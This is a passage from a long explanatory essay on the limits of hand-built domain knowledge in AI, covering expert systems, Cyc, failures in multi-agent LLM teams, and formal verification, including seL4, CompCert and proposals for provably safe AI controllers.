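The check also covers only what the program records, because a program can't flag an unusual feature it has no way to represent. If the form has no field for age, the child's results look like those of an unusual adult. Developers could add more fields and rules if writing them took less work, and one extra rule about fluids would have fixed MYCIN's advice on cholera. But to remove the risk, they would need to list in advance everything that might matter, which brings back the qualification problem.

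### New rules that disturb old ones

New rules can also interfere with old ones, as XCON's developers found. In medicine, a rule that an expert adds to correct one patient's report may change other patients' reports, including some that the program used to get right.

Another early system, GARVAN-ES1, helped an Australian laboratory interpret thyroid tests. *A formal framework to build domain knowledge ontologies for ripple-down rules-based systems* describes it as one of the first four medical expert systems in routine clinical use. Difficulties in maintaining it led Paul Compton and R. Jansen to propose "ripple-down rules" in 1988. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, an annotated reading list from UNSW, they believed that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion, but instead justify it in a way that depends on the context. Compton and Jansen therefore waited until the program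 got a case wrong and asked the expert to correct that case, instead of asking for general rules.

A simplified example for thyroid tests shows how the corrections fit together. TSH is a hormone that makes the thyroid gland work harder. Doctors give another hormone, thyroxine, to patients with an underactive thyroid.

1. The laboratory starts with one rule. If TSH is high, report a possible underactive thyroid.
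2. A patient with high TSH is already taking thyroxine. The expert rejects the report and adds an exception: if the patient takes thyroxine, report that the dose may be too low.
3. Another patient started thyroxine two weeks ago, which is too recent for TSH to have settled. The expert adds an exception to the exception: if treatment began less than six weeks ago, advise repeating the test later.

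The program applies the third rule only to cases that satisfy the first two, so it cannot affect a patient who doesn't take thyroxine. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule. When the expert adds an exception, it must include at least one condition that is true of the new case and false of the stored one. In step 3, the second patient had been on thyroxine for years, so the length of treatment distinguishes the two cases. The expert doesn't need to understand the rest of the rules, and the laboratory can keep using the program while people correct it.

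The method worked in practice. *Paul Compton's home page* describes PEIRS, which interpreted chemical pathology reports, as the first of these systems in clinical use. Pathologists maintained it themselves, according to the title of a 1993 article. It grew to 2,000 rules, but Compton thinks its design limited it by allowing only one conclusion per case. A later version of the method allows several, for example when a patient has both a thyroid problem and a kidney problem.

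Ripple-down rules also have drawbacks. An expert may have to enter the same general fact in many places. If new equipment raises all the laboratory's TSH readings by 10 percent, someone may need to correct every branch that mentions TSH. A new exception can still be wrong for later patients who follow the same path. The method also repairs only the mistakes that someone notices, so it suits a laboratory where a pathologist already reads the reports.

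Interference between rules is therefore a problem mainly because it makes corrections take more work. A better structure made the corrections much easier to add, even though people still had to write each one.

### Micro-worlds and ordinary situations

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that no number of such repairs would produce everyday competence. Around 1970, Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were studying "micro-worlds", simplified settings with few kinds of object and few possible actions. The best-known micro-world program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, moved simulated blocks around a table and discussed them in English. Researchers hoped to make the micro-worlds gradually larger and more realistic until they resembled ordinary life.

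Dreyfus replied in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do* that a micro-world is not a small piece of the ordinary world. People understand a situation, such as buying something in a shop, against a background of shared practices that they rarely think about. Researchers make a micro-world by removing that background, so joining many micro-worlds does not put it back.

A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks the user owned, and the program would then answer questions about them correctly. But it had no rules for concluding that the owner could sell a block, lend it to a friend, or object if someone took it. A programmer could add a rule about selling, but selling involves money, agreement and promises, which would need further rules. If Dreyfus was right, adding rules could never complete this knowledge, because much of it consists of skills and habits rather than facts.

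Lenat argued, with Cyc, that people could write down the background knowledge too, given enough time. A better defence of building one domain at a time is that much useful work doesn't need that knowledge. XCON, for example, could configure a computer without any information about what it means to own one. Companies, laboratories and examiners have already turned many situations into something like micro-worlds, with order forms, standard tests and marking schemes.

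This reply works as long as someone translates the ordinary situation into the domain's terms. One AP-style question used to demonstrate AURA describes a student who looks at a cell through an electron microscope and sees a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole. AURA's developers taught questioners to leave out the microscope because it has no bearing on the answer. But the microscope would be the one detail to keep in a question about how scientists see such small structures. AURA had no rule for making this distinction, which its users could make without one. Language models can now do much of this translation, but they learned it from huge amounts of text, so their success doesn't show that anyone could have written the background by hand.

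## Can separately written domains be joined into one system?

Two pieces of knowledge that are each sensible can produce nonsense when combined. In the 1970s the computer scientist James Meehan wrote TALE-SPIN, a program that made up short stories. It represented a fall as gravity moving someone downwards. It also had a rule that anyone in a river drowned unless they could swim or had a friend to pull them out. When a character in one story fell into a river, the program put gravity in the river too and concluded that gravity drowned, because it had no limbs to swim with and no friends to pull it out.

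Meehan could repair both parts because he had written them. Repairs are harder when separate teams have written whole domains, because the teams may use the same word to mean different things. For example, a program that calculates doses may treat everyone aged 12 or over as an adult, since they all take the same dose, while a program that prepares consent forms treats only people aged 18 or over as adults. If the dosing program passes on "the patient is an adult" for a 14-year-old, the other program will prepare the wrong form.

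Teams can also agree on a word but make different assumptions. Accountants usually value a factory's machines on the assumption that the company will stay in business. A lawyer handling a bankruptcy assumes that it won't, and values the same machines at what they would fetch in a sale. Both figures correctly answer "What are the machines worth?", but a reader can't tell from either figure which assumption was made.

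Some tasks span several domains. Suppose the managers of a chemical plant must decide whether to stop production for repairs just before a large order is due. An engineering program can estimate the risk of a leak, a finance program the cost of a late delivery, and a legal program the penalties for each. None of them has a standard for weighing the risk of a leak against the cost of a late delivery.

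### Counting the connections

If any domain may need to work with any other, developers have to consider every pair. Fifty domains form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2), which would take roughly 25 person-years at one week of work per pair. Some problems appear only when three domains are combined, and 50 domains form 19,600 triples (50 × 49 × 48 / 6).

| Domains | Pairs | Triples | Translations to a common interface |
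|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 50 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 100 |

A patient may take an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure, a diuretic for swollen legs and an NSAID for a painful knee, perhaps from three doctors. Each drug weakens one of the ways the kidneys keep up the pressure they need to filter blood. The three together are known to be more likely to cause sudden kidney damage than any two, so a system that checked only pairs would understate the danger.

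Most combinations of domains don't matter. In Drexler's example of a chemical plant, the chemists and the customer-service staff need little from each other. If only one pair in ten matters, 50 domains need about 120 connections, but someone still has to find out which pairs matter.

A common interface can avoid this growth. Each team translates its own domain to and from one shared vocabulary, so the fifty-first domain needs one new translation instead of 50 new connections. The FDA's drug table works like this on a small scale, with enzymes as the shared vocabulary. With 31 entries, such a table would cover all 228 combinations in EMA's test set.

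The table saves this work because the whole effect passes through the enzyme. It doesn't cover warfarin taken with an NSAID, where the danger arises elsewhere. An interface is enough only if it carries everything one domain needs from another. "Adult" has to come with an age or a definition, and the value of the machines has to come with the assumption that the company will survive. Many results also need units, a date, a source and some measure of confidence. For the three drugs, the interface needs a term for filtering pressure in the kidneys, so that a program can combine the effects recorded in each domain. Nobody then has to write an entry for every set of three drugs, but someone must first have realised that these drugs' effects combine in the kidneys.

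### Lenat's case for content

Cyc was the largest attempt to write such common ground by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, after two of his earlier programs had stalled. AM, from 1976, searched for interesting mathematics using 115 starting concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It arrived at ideas such as prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to find. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 rules and that each rule contributed to about 24 discoveries, so AM could make about as many discoveries as it had rules. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules, but it eventually ran out of discoveries too.

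Lenat concluded that these programs stalled because they contained too little knowledge. In 1993 he and his colleague Ramanathan Guha wrote that a lack of content was the main limit on AI, and that researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting the architecture of an otherwise empty system.

He also rejected the idea that many small expert systems would combine into a general one. Each simplifies the world in its own way, so he expected that they would never fit together without a shared base of common sense. One of his examples was a medical program that receives a description of a rusty car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles.

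*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the project as an expert system whose domain is all everyday objects and actions. It includes the facts that people have to be awake to eat and cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Reference books omit such facts because every reader already knows them. Lenat argued that a program needs them before it can learn much by reading. In "the box is in the pen", for example, the pen must be an enclosure, while in "the pen is in the box" it is probably for writing. A program can choose the right meaning if it has facts about the usual sizes of pens and boxes, but without them it will misread some of the sentences from which it might have learned them. Lenat's solution was for people to write the first million assertions by hand.

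### How Cyc stores an assertion

Cyc's language, CycL, is a version of formal logic. The relation "isa" puts a thing in a category, and "genls" puts a category inside a larger one. In simplified form, two assertions might read:

- (isa Socrates Human)
- (genls Human Mammal)

Cyc can infer from these that Socrates is a mammal. A rule uses variables. For example, (implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X)) means that anything human is mortal.

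Events take more care. An assertion such as (gives John Mary Book1) has no room for the date, the place or John's reasons. Cyc's developers therefore give the event its own name and attach facts to it one at a time:

- (isa Event123 Giving)
- (giver Event123 John)
- (receiver Event123 Mary)
- (objectGiven Event123 Book1)

Someone writing a legal domain can later add that the book was a loan, and someone writing a calendar domain can add the date, without either changing what the other wrote.

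Lenat's team began Cyc with a simpler language, but it was awkward for expressing relations among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), beliefs, and statements about other statements. The team moved to a richer logic and gave up completeness, the guarantee that a system will find every conclusion that follows from its contents. General reasoning in the richer logic was also slow, so the developers added specialised reasoning programs, and by 2007 there were more than 1,000. Each was fast at one type of problem and posted its results on a shared "blackboard" for the others. In 2010 the developers switched off the most general reasoner because Cyc ran faster without it. Cyc's domains shared a language, but most of the reasoning stayed specialised.

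General rules can avoid some of the growth in connections. Cyc covered about 1,000 occupations. Its developers wrote about 1,000 rules such as "surgeons are doctors", plus one general rule that two occupations are probably independent unless one is a type of the other. Lenat estimated that relating the occupations pair by pair, with rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", would have taken another million rules.

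### Microtheories

Other assertions conflict. People can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. During heart surgery, however, the surgeon can see a heart, and in total darkness nobody can see anything. If Cyc held all these assertions in a single pool, it would contain contradictions, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

Cyc keeps such assertions apart in microtheories, which are sets of assertions that rest on the same assumptions. Lenat compares them to the plates in a suit of armour, each of them small and rigid and joined to its neighbours at a few points. An assertion can move from one context to another as follows:

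1. "You can see other people's noses" belongs to an everyday context, which assumes, among other things, that there is enough light.
2. A context for camping trips does not assume enough light, because a trip includes nights.
3. Cyc imports the assertion into the camping context and adds the missing assumption, so that it becomes "if there is enough light, you can see other people's noses".
4. On a dark night the condition is false, so the imported assertion has no effect.

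The same procedure would handle the factory's machines. The accountant's figure would enter the bankruptcy domain as "if the company stays in business, the machines are worth this much", and the program would not use the figure.

The procedure depends on someone having listed the assumption. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. Bronze does remain bronze when it melts, but nobody had entered the fact that a statue has to keep its shape. McCarthy's qualification problem therefore arises again where two domains meet, here materials and made objects. Microtheories also don't determine which context fits a given situation. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 of them, some up to 50 levels deep in the hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran studied the version that Lenat's company released to researchers and found that a trained specialist could need several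 minutes to choose the right microtheory for a new assertion.

Lenat's team also tried numbers like MYCIN's certainty factors and gave them up. Any two numbers can be compared, so someone who wanted one rule to slightly outweigh another had to choose a number that also fit with everyone else's. Lenat reports that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats most assertions as true by default, records that some are more likely than others, and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

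### The promised shift to reading

Lenat expected writing knowledge by hand to be a temporary stage. In 1991 he expected Cyc to reach about 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995, and after that to pick up new knowledge more easily by reading than from its authors. By 1995 the team had spent about a hundred person-years and written about a million assertions by hand, using about 100,000 concepts. Lenat wrote that Cyc was moving towards being able to support learning from text, and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high. In 2001 he predicted that volunteers on the internet would bring the total to 100 million by 2007.

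The total was about 25 million in 2021. In 2006 Lenat's colleagues reported on a system that searched for new facts and used Cyc to check them. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct, so people still had to read them all. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked each assertion by hand before adding it to Cyc.

### What Cyc delivered

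MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for its help preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

The hospital's system helped researchers find groups of patients. A researcher typed a phrase such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve". Cyc offered possible interpretations, the researcher picked the right ones, and Cyc turned them into a query for the hospital's records. Lenat said in 2019 that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 percent of Cyc's total, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries predated the project.

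If those figures are right, they are the best evidence that a shared base reduces the work of adding new domains. But they come from Cyc's founder, and they don't show how many of the reused assertions the job required. A program built only for heart surgery might have answered the same queries without most of them.

Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* puts the project at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. An obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, gives more than 25 million rules and more than 2,000 person-years. Dividing $200 million by 30 million gives about $6.70 per rule, but this is a poor guide to what hand-written knowledge costs. In 1995 Cyc held about a million hand-written assertions and "millions more" that software had inferred from them and stored. If there were three million inferred assertions, counting them would cut the apparent cost per assertion by three-quarters, even though the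 amount of work was the same. Cyc's developers could also have lowered the average by writing a million trivial rules, such as that surgeons are not masons.

Assertions also differ in difficulty. Around 1989 the team estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes, including interviews and testing. Later, lightly trained specialists could add up to 100 facts an hour to a database of terrorist groups and attacks, or as little as 36 seconds per fact. An average time per assertion would therefore be misleading for both rules and facts.

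In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. The project used about 2,000 person-years and produced at least 50 times as many assertions as his higher estimate, but Cyc did not reach the stage where it could read for itself.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Lenat's diagnosis on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but he considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's life. He thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation plausible, that programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge, and that researchers kept starting from scratch instead of adding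 to a shared store.

Yudkowsky answered by listing some of his earlier essays. One of them, "Artificial Addition", describes imaginary engineers who don't understand arithmetic and try to build a calculator by entering one sum at a time. A table for adding any two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, and a table for numbers below 1,000 needs a million, while a short procedure for carrying digits works for numbers of any length. If intelligence is like addition, a project that always needs more facts lacks the procedure that generates them. Another essay compares a word in a database to a lever removed from its machine, because the word lacks the processes that give it meaning in a human mind.

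Hanson thought Lenat's team would probably agree with all of this. He conceded that Cyc covered only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. But he thought no other store of knowledge came close to it in size and integration, and that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's. He also expected programs to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing.

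That last prediction was wrong, because language models learned from ordinary writing and their developers did not have to import Cyc first. The models did need an enormous amount of content, as Lenat and Hanson would have expected. Large neural networks also don't much resemble the elegant probabilistic methods that Yudkowsky preferred to Lenat's logic. A general system does seem to need a vast store of everyday knowledge, as Lenat thought, but people don't seem to have needed to write it down for the system.

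### How fair was the test?

Later reviewers mostly judged Cyc harshly. Ernest Davis and Marcus, who were sympathetic to its methods, wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what it had achieved because nobody had published a systematic evaluation. In 2016 Davis reported that most AI researchers regarded it as an elaborate failure, and he suggested that Lenat's team choose any task on which Cyc clearly did well. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. The software developer Stephen Wolfram was kinder in *Logic, Math and AI*, calling Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that at least showed that describing the world takes more than logic.

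A shortage of money would explain why Cyc grew slowly, but not why it still depended on its authors after passing 10 million assertions, the size at which Lenat had expected it to learn mainly by reading. Defenders can argue that Cyc was always underfunded. It received $200 million over 40 years, or $5 million a year, enough for about 50 people. Much of that came from contracts for particular customers, and Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go. The threshold for learning by reading may be far higher than 10 million assertions, but then nobody can say how much money would have been enough to reach it.

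Another defence is that critics applied the wrong test. Guha and Lenat wrote in 1993 that Cyc was an engineering project to build a shared resource for other programs, not an experiment to test a hypothesis. By that standard, it should be enough that other programs found Cyc useful. Customers paid for it for decades, but OpenCyc, a free subset released in 2001, led to few lasting applications, and the company withdrew it in 2017. Late in life, Lenat proposed another use. According to Stanford Magazine, he argued that building a common-sense engine like Cyc into language models could make them more trustworthy and predictable. This would test whether Cyc's contents are good for checking answers, not whether Cyc could have learned by reading.

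### Joining language models

Language models can pass instructions and results to each other in English, so developers can now join programs without using a formal language like CycL. English can express beliefs, exceptions and assumptions, but a message can still leave them out. The statement "the patient is an adult" is as ambiguous between two language models as between two older programs.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that general ability might first appear in a network of agents (language models that use tools and can take several steps towards a goal), none of which is general by itself. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and illustrate it with a financial report that no single agent could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent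 C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to specialise partly because the largest models cost too much for most tasks. Developers also give a model instructions and tools for one field, which can make it worse at others. They think the specialists could work together through common protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. The spread of these standards, they think, could matter as much as better individual agents. If so, general ability might arrive suddenly, when someone adds a better orchestrator to a network whose members already have the necessary skills. Human specialists could also supply some of the missing skills.

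With a protocol, each agent needs one connection instead of one for every other agent. The protocol defines the format of a message, but the sender still decides most of what it means.

The hypothesis also only partly supports building competence one domain at a time. The specialists that Tomašev and colleagues describe may be copies of a single base model, which they count as an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. In that case, what the specialists have in common comes from one general training run. Their picture of weak individual agents is also out of date. They noted that most models could manage only software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. By May 2026, the research organisation METR put the figure for a leading model at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

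### Where hand-offs fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied how teams of language models go wrong in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected more than 1,600 records of teams at work, from seven popular software frameworks. They analysed 150 of the records closely to draw up a list of 14 kinds of failure, and then used a language model to label the full set. The failures fall into three groups:

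| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | ignoring the task's instructions, unclear roles | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | lost context, conflicting assumptions, ignored input | 32.3% |
| Verification | stopping too early, accepting a wrong result | 23.5% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists these shares, while *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives about 42 percent for design and 37 percent for misalignment. In both breakdowns, roughly a third of the failures arose between agents. This is only a rough measure of the failures caused by joining agents. The misalignment group includes agents that acted against their own reasoning, which an agent could also do alone, and the design group includes badly described roles, which matter only in a team. *Beyond the Leaderboard* also reports that better prompts were not enough to fix the failures,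 and developers had to change the structure of the teams.

Small losses add up over a chain of hand-offs. If each hand-off has a 95 percent chance of passing on everything that matters, and the chances are independent, ten in a row succeed only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a check after each hand-off catches four errors in five, the chance per hand-off rises to 99 percent and the chance for all ten to about 90 percent. But checks often fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied Cemri's categories to newer models and found that an agent had wrongly approved a result in 66 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 percent. Some of the gap between failed and successful runs is unsurprising, since an agent that gives a wrong answer has often approved it first. The paper's proposed remedy is to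 verify results with ordinary code instead of the language model.

Checking each agent separately is also not enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so someone has to check the whole system too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also warns that a team can fail in ways that none of its members does alone. For example, the accountant's and the lawyer's figures for the same machines would both pass a check within their own domains.

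The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied faced a fairly easy version of the joining problem, because their members shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private context, as agents from different companies would. Some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found, such as losing a shared conversation history, disappear in this setting. New ones occur before any work begins, when an agent fails to discover that another has the skill it needs, or when its choice of partner depends on how someone worded a description. Agents also delegate a task and then fail to use the result, or distort its scope as they pass it on.

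Cemri's list also leaves out many faults that developers meet in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub and found that 63 percent were of types not on the list, although the list makes finer distinctions about coordination.

Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise patchwork AGI by looking for groups of agents that, across a wide range of domains, routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. A fair version of this test would give the lone agent the same tools as the group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites such a comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or beat the teams at much lower cost. With a search engine, a document parser and somewhere to run code, Agent A might have written the financial report by itself.

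## What does formal verification show about exact specifications?

Checks in teams of language models often fail because one model is judging another's work. Formal verification, which researchers used to check the ACAS X table, is much stricter because its proofs cover every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought to test. Verified systems are therefore good evidence of what developers gain by specifying a domain exactly, and of which mistakes remain.

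Every such proof shows that if its assumptions hold, everything the modelled system can do satisfies the specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system, such as a program's code together with the meaning of each instruction. The assumptions cover what the model leaves out. For example, the ACAS X proof assumes perfect sensors. A system with a correct proof can still fail if the specification is wrong, the real system differs from the model, or an assumption is false.

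### Specifying a sort

Sorting a list of numbers is one of the simplest tasks in computing, and most people would say that a sorting program is correct if its output is in order. But a program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3, so the right answer is 1, 3, 3. Adding requirements one at a time rules out the wrong answers only gradually:

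| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| It has as many numbers as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input occurs in it | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each number occurs exactly as often as in the input | none |

The last requirement makes the three before it unnecessary, so the full specification has two parts:

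out[i] ≤ out[i + 1] for every position i before the last, and count(x, out) = count(x, in) for every number x

This specification still leaves gaps. It describes the output, so a program that runs forever without producing any doesn't violate it, and developers have to prove separately that the program finishes. It also covers only numbers. A clerk who sorts staff records by name and then by department probably expects the names within each department to stay in order, which would need another requirement.

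The model of the computer can also be wrong. Many sorting programs repeatedly split a list in half, and find the middle position as (low + high) / 2. This formula is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but many programs store positions in 32 bits, which can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. In a list of more than about 1.1 billion items, low + high can exceed that limit and come out negative, and the program crashes. In the 1980s, Jon Bentley used the same formula in a search program that he proved correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, but his proof assumed whole numbers with no upper limit. In 2006 the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported that the error had been in Java's standard library for about nine years.

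### A verified operating system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. It was the first general-purpose kernel with a proof that its code meets its specification, which its developers in Sydney completed in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. It took up 200,000 lines itself, or about 27 for every line it covered. The project took about 25 person-years in total. Designing and writing the kernel took only about 2.2 of them.

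The developers described the kernel at two levels above the C code, with an abstract description at the top and a detailed design between it and the code. The abstract description specifies what each operation does but not how. For example, it requires the scheduler to pick some program that is ready to run, while the C code keeps the ready programs in lists and takes the first one from the right list. The developers defined when a state of the C code matches a state of the abstract description. They then proved that for every step the C code can take from a matching state, the abstract description allows a step that leads to another matching state. If the two match at the start, they therefore match however long the kernel runs. The developers did the proof in two stages, first from the abstract description to the design and then from the design to the code.

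Most of the work was proving facts about the kernel that had to be true for the steps to match, such as that every reference points to an object of the expected type. The developers proved more than 150 of these facts, and this work took up about 80 percent of the first stage's effort. The proof shows that the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or follow a reference to nothing, as long as the assumptions hold.

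Before the second stage of the proof began, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 faults in the C code. The proof uncovered 144 more. Slides from NICTA (2009), the research organisation where the group then worked, also list about 150 faults in the design and about 150 in the specification. A proof fails wherever two levels disagree, and the developers then have to decide which level is wrong. They often decided it was the specification. The proof would still have succeeded if both levels had contained the same mistake.

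seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers still take on trust. They assume that the hardware works, and that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that no device with direct access to memory, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel. The proof that programs can't read each other's secrets covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that the model leaves out timing. A program might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes. Some assumptions have disappeared since 2009. At first the developers had to trust the compiler, the program that turns C code into processor instructions, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output for seL4.

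A short list of assumptions lets a reviewer concentrate on those items instead of reading thousands of lines of code. The proof also helps with maintenance. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report keeping it current for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed. When a change breaks part of the proof, the proof checker identifies the step that no longer works. XCON's staff had no such warning when a new rule interfered with an old one.

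In its slides, NICTA put the cost of the seL4 proof at $6 million. It estimated that conventional certification to a high security standard would cost $87 million, using a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code. But few programs need that certification, so for most the relevant comparison is with ordinary development. NICTA estimated that building a similar kernel in the ordinary way takes four to six person-years, while the part of the proof specific to seL4 took 11, or one for about every 680 lines. At that rate, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take nearly 60,000 person-years, and more if the work grows faster than the amount of code. Language models can now write many proofs themselves, which may change this estimate a great deal.

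### Where the remaining errors lay

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding call from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the compiler needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults in compilers, including GCC and LLVM, which much of the world's software depends on. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found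 no faults in its middle stages of compilation, where every other compiler they tested had faults.

The faults they found in CompCert lay outside the proof or in its assumptions. Some were in an early stage that Leroy's team had not verified. Another came from the team's model of the processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a number, but the model set no limit on the number's size, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The next program in the chain rejected that instruction, which exposed the mistake.

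Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for the errors left in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in 2017. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate, for example to keep identical copies of the same data. By reading code and testing it, they found 16 faults:

| Where the fault lay | Faults |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk or clients | 11 |
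| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

In one case, the verified part relied on no message arriving twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that sometimes delivers duplicates. Some of the faults could crash servers or give clients wrong results. But Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to coordinate. These rules are notoriously hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs. The researchers then wrote a testing toolkit for the unproven parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults automatically.

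These samples are small, and failing to find faults doesn't prove that there are none. But in CompCert and the distributed systems, the proofs seem to have removed most of the errors from the parts they covered, and most of the remaining errors were at the boundaries of those parts. This is encouraging for a single well-specified domain, but less so for a collection of domains, because every connection between them adds a boundary. If a verified dosing program and a verified consent-form program exchange results through unverified code, or define "adult" differently, the two proofs don't rule out the errors that result.

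### Proofs about the physical world

The specification for a kernel covers only the contents of memory and the calls that programs make, but one for an AI system that runs a power station has to cover the power station itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a design for such cases: a world model of the system's surroundings, a specification of which effects on those surroundings are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Ideally the result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

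A water tank is a simple example. Suppose the tank is 10 metres deep and a controller reads the level once a minute. The world model says that an open valve raises the level by at most 0.5 metres a minute, and that a closed valve lets nothing in. The specification says that the tank must never overflow. The controller opens the valve only when the level is at or below 9 metres. If the level starts at or below 9.5 metres, the verifier needs to check only two cases:

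1. If the level is at or below 9 metres, it will be at or below 9.5 metres a minute later.
2. If the level is between 9 and 9.5 metres, the valve is shut and the level doesn't rise.

The level stays at or below 9.5 metres in both cases, and the two cases cover every possible level and every pattern of water use, so the level will never exceed 9.5 metres. No number of test runs could cover all of these possibilities.

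The statement "the level never exceeds 9.5 metres" is a simple certificate, a piece of evidence that is much easier to check than to find. For a large system controlled by a neural network, finding a certificate may be very hard. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes using powerful AI systems for the search. Nobody has to trust these systems, because a small, verified program checks the certificates they find. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "gatekeeper". AI systems help experts write the world model and the specification, people review both, and another AI system may act only if it comes with a valid proof. He contrasts this with ordinary safety testing, in which evaluators try a finite set of questions and learn little about the rest.

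His example of a specification for an AI controller is, in words:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, who would not have been harmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

The verifier has to compare each possible future with a second version in which the AI does nothing. A controller that never does anything passes automatically, like the empty list, so the developers also need a specification of success at the task. The formula covers whether anyone is harmed, but not how many people or how badly. Unless the definition of "harmed" accounts for these, the formula allows a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing a million people but rules out a 1-in-5,000 chance of a bruise. The period the limit covers also matters. If the limit applies to each day separately, and the days are independent, it allows about a 3.6 percent chance of harm over a year (1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵). Experts could settle all of these points, but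 they would have to decide what risk is acceptable in each case, and mathematicians can't decide that for them.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification can't give strong guarantees about the dangers people worry about most. He points out that a proof only covers a model of the world, which is never the same as the world itself. Even if the proof is correct, the tank could overflow because of heavy rain, a leaking valve or a stuck sensor.

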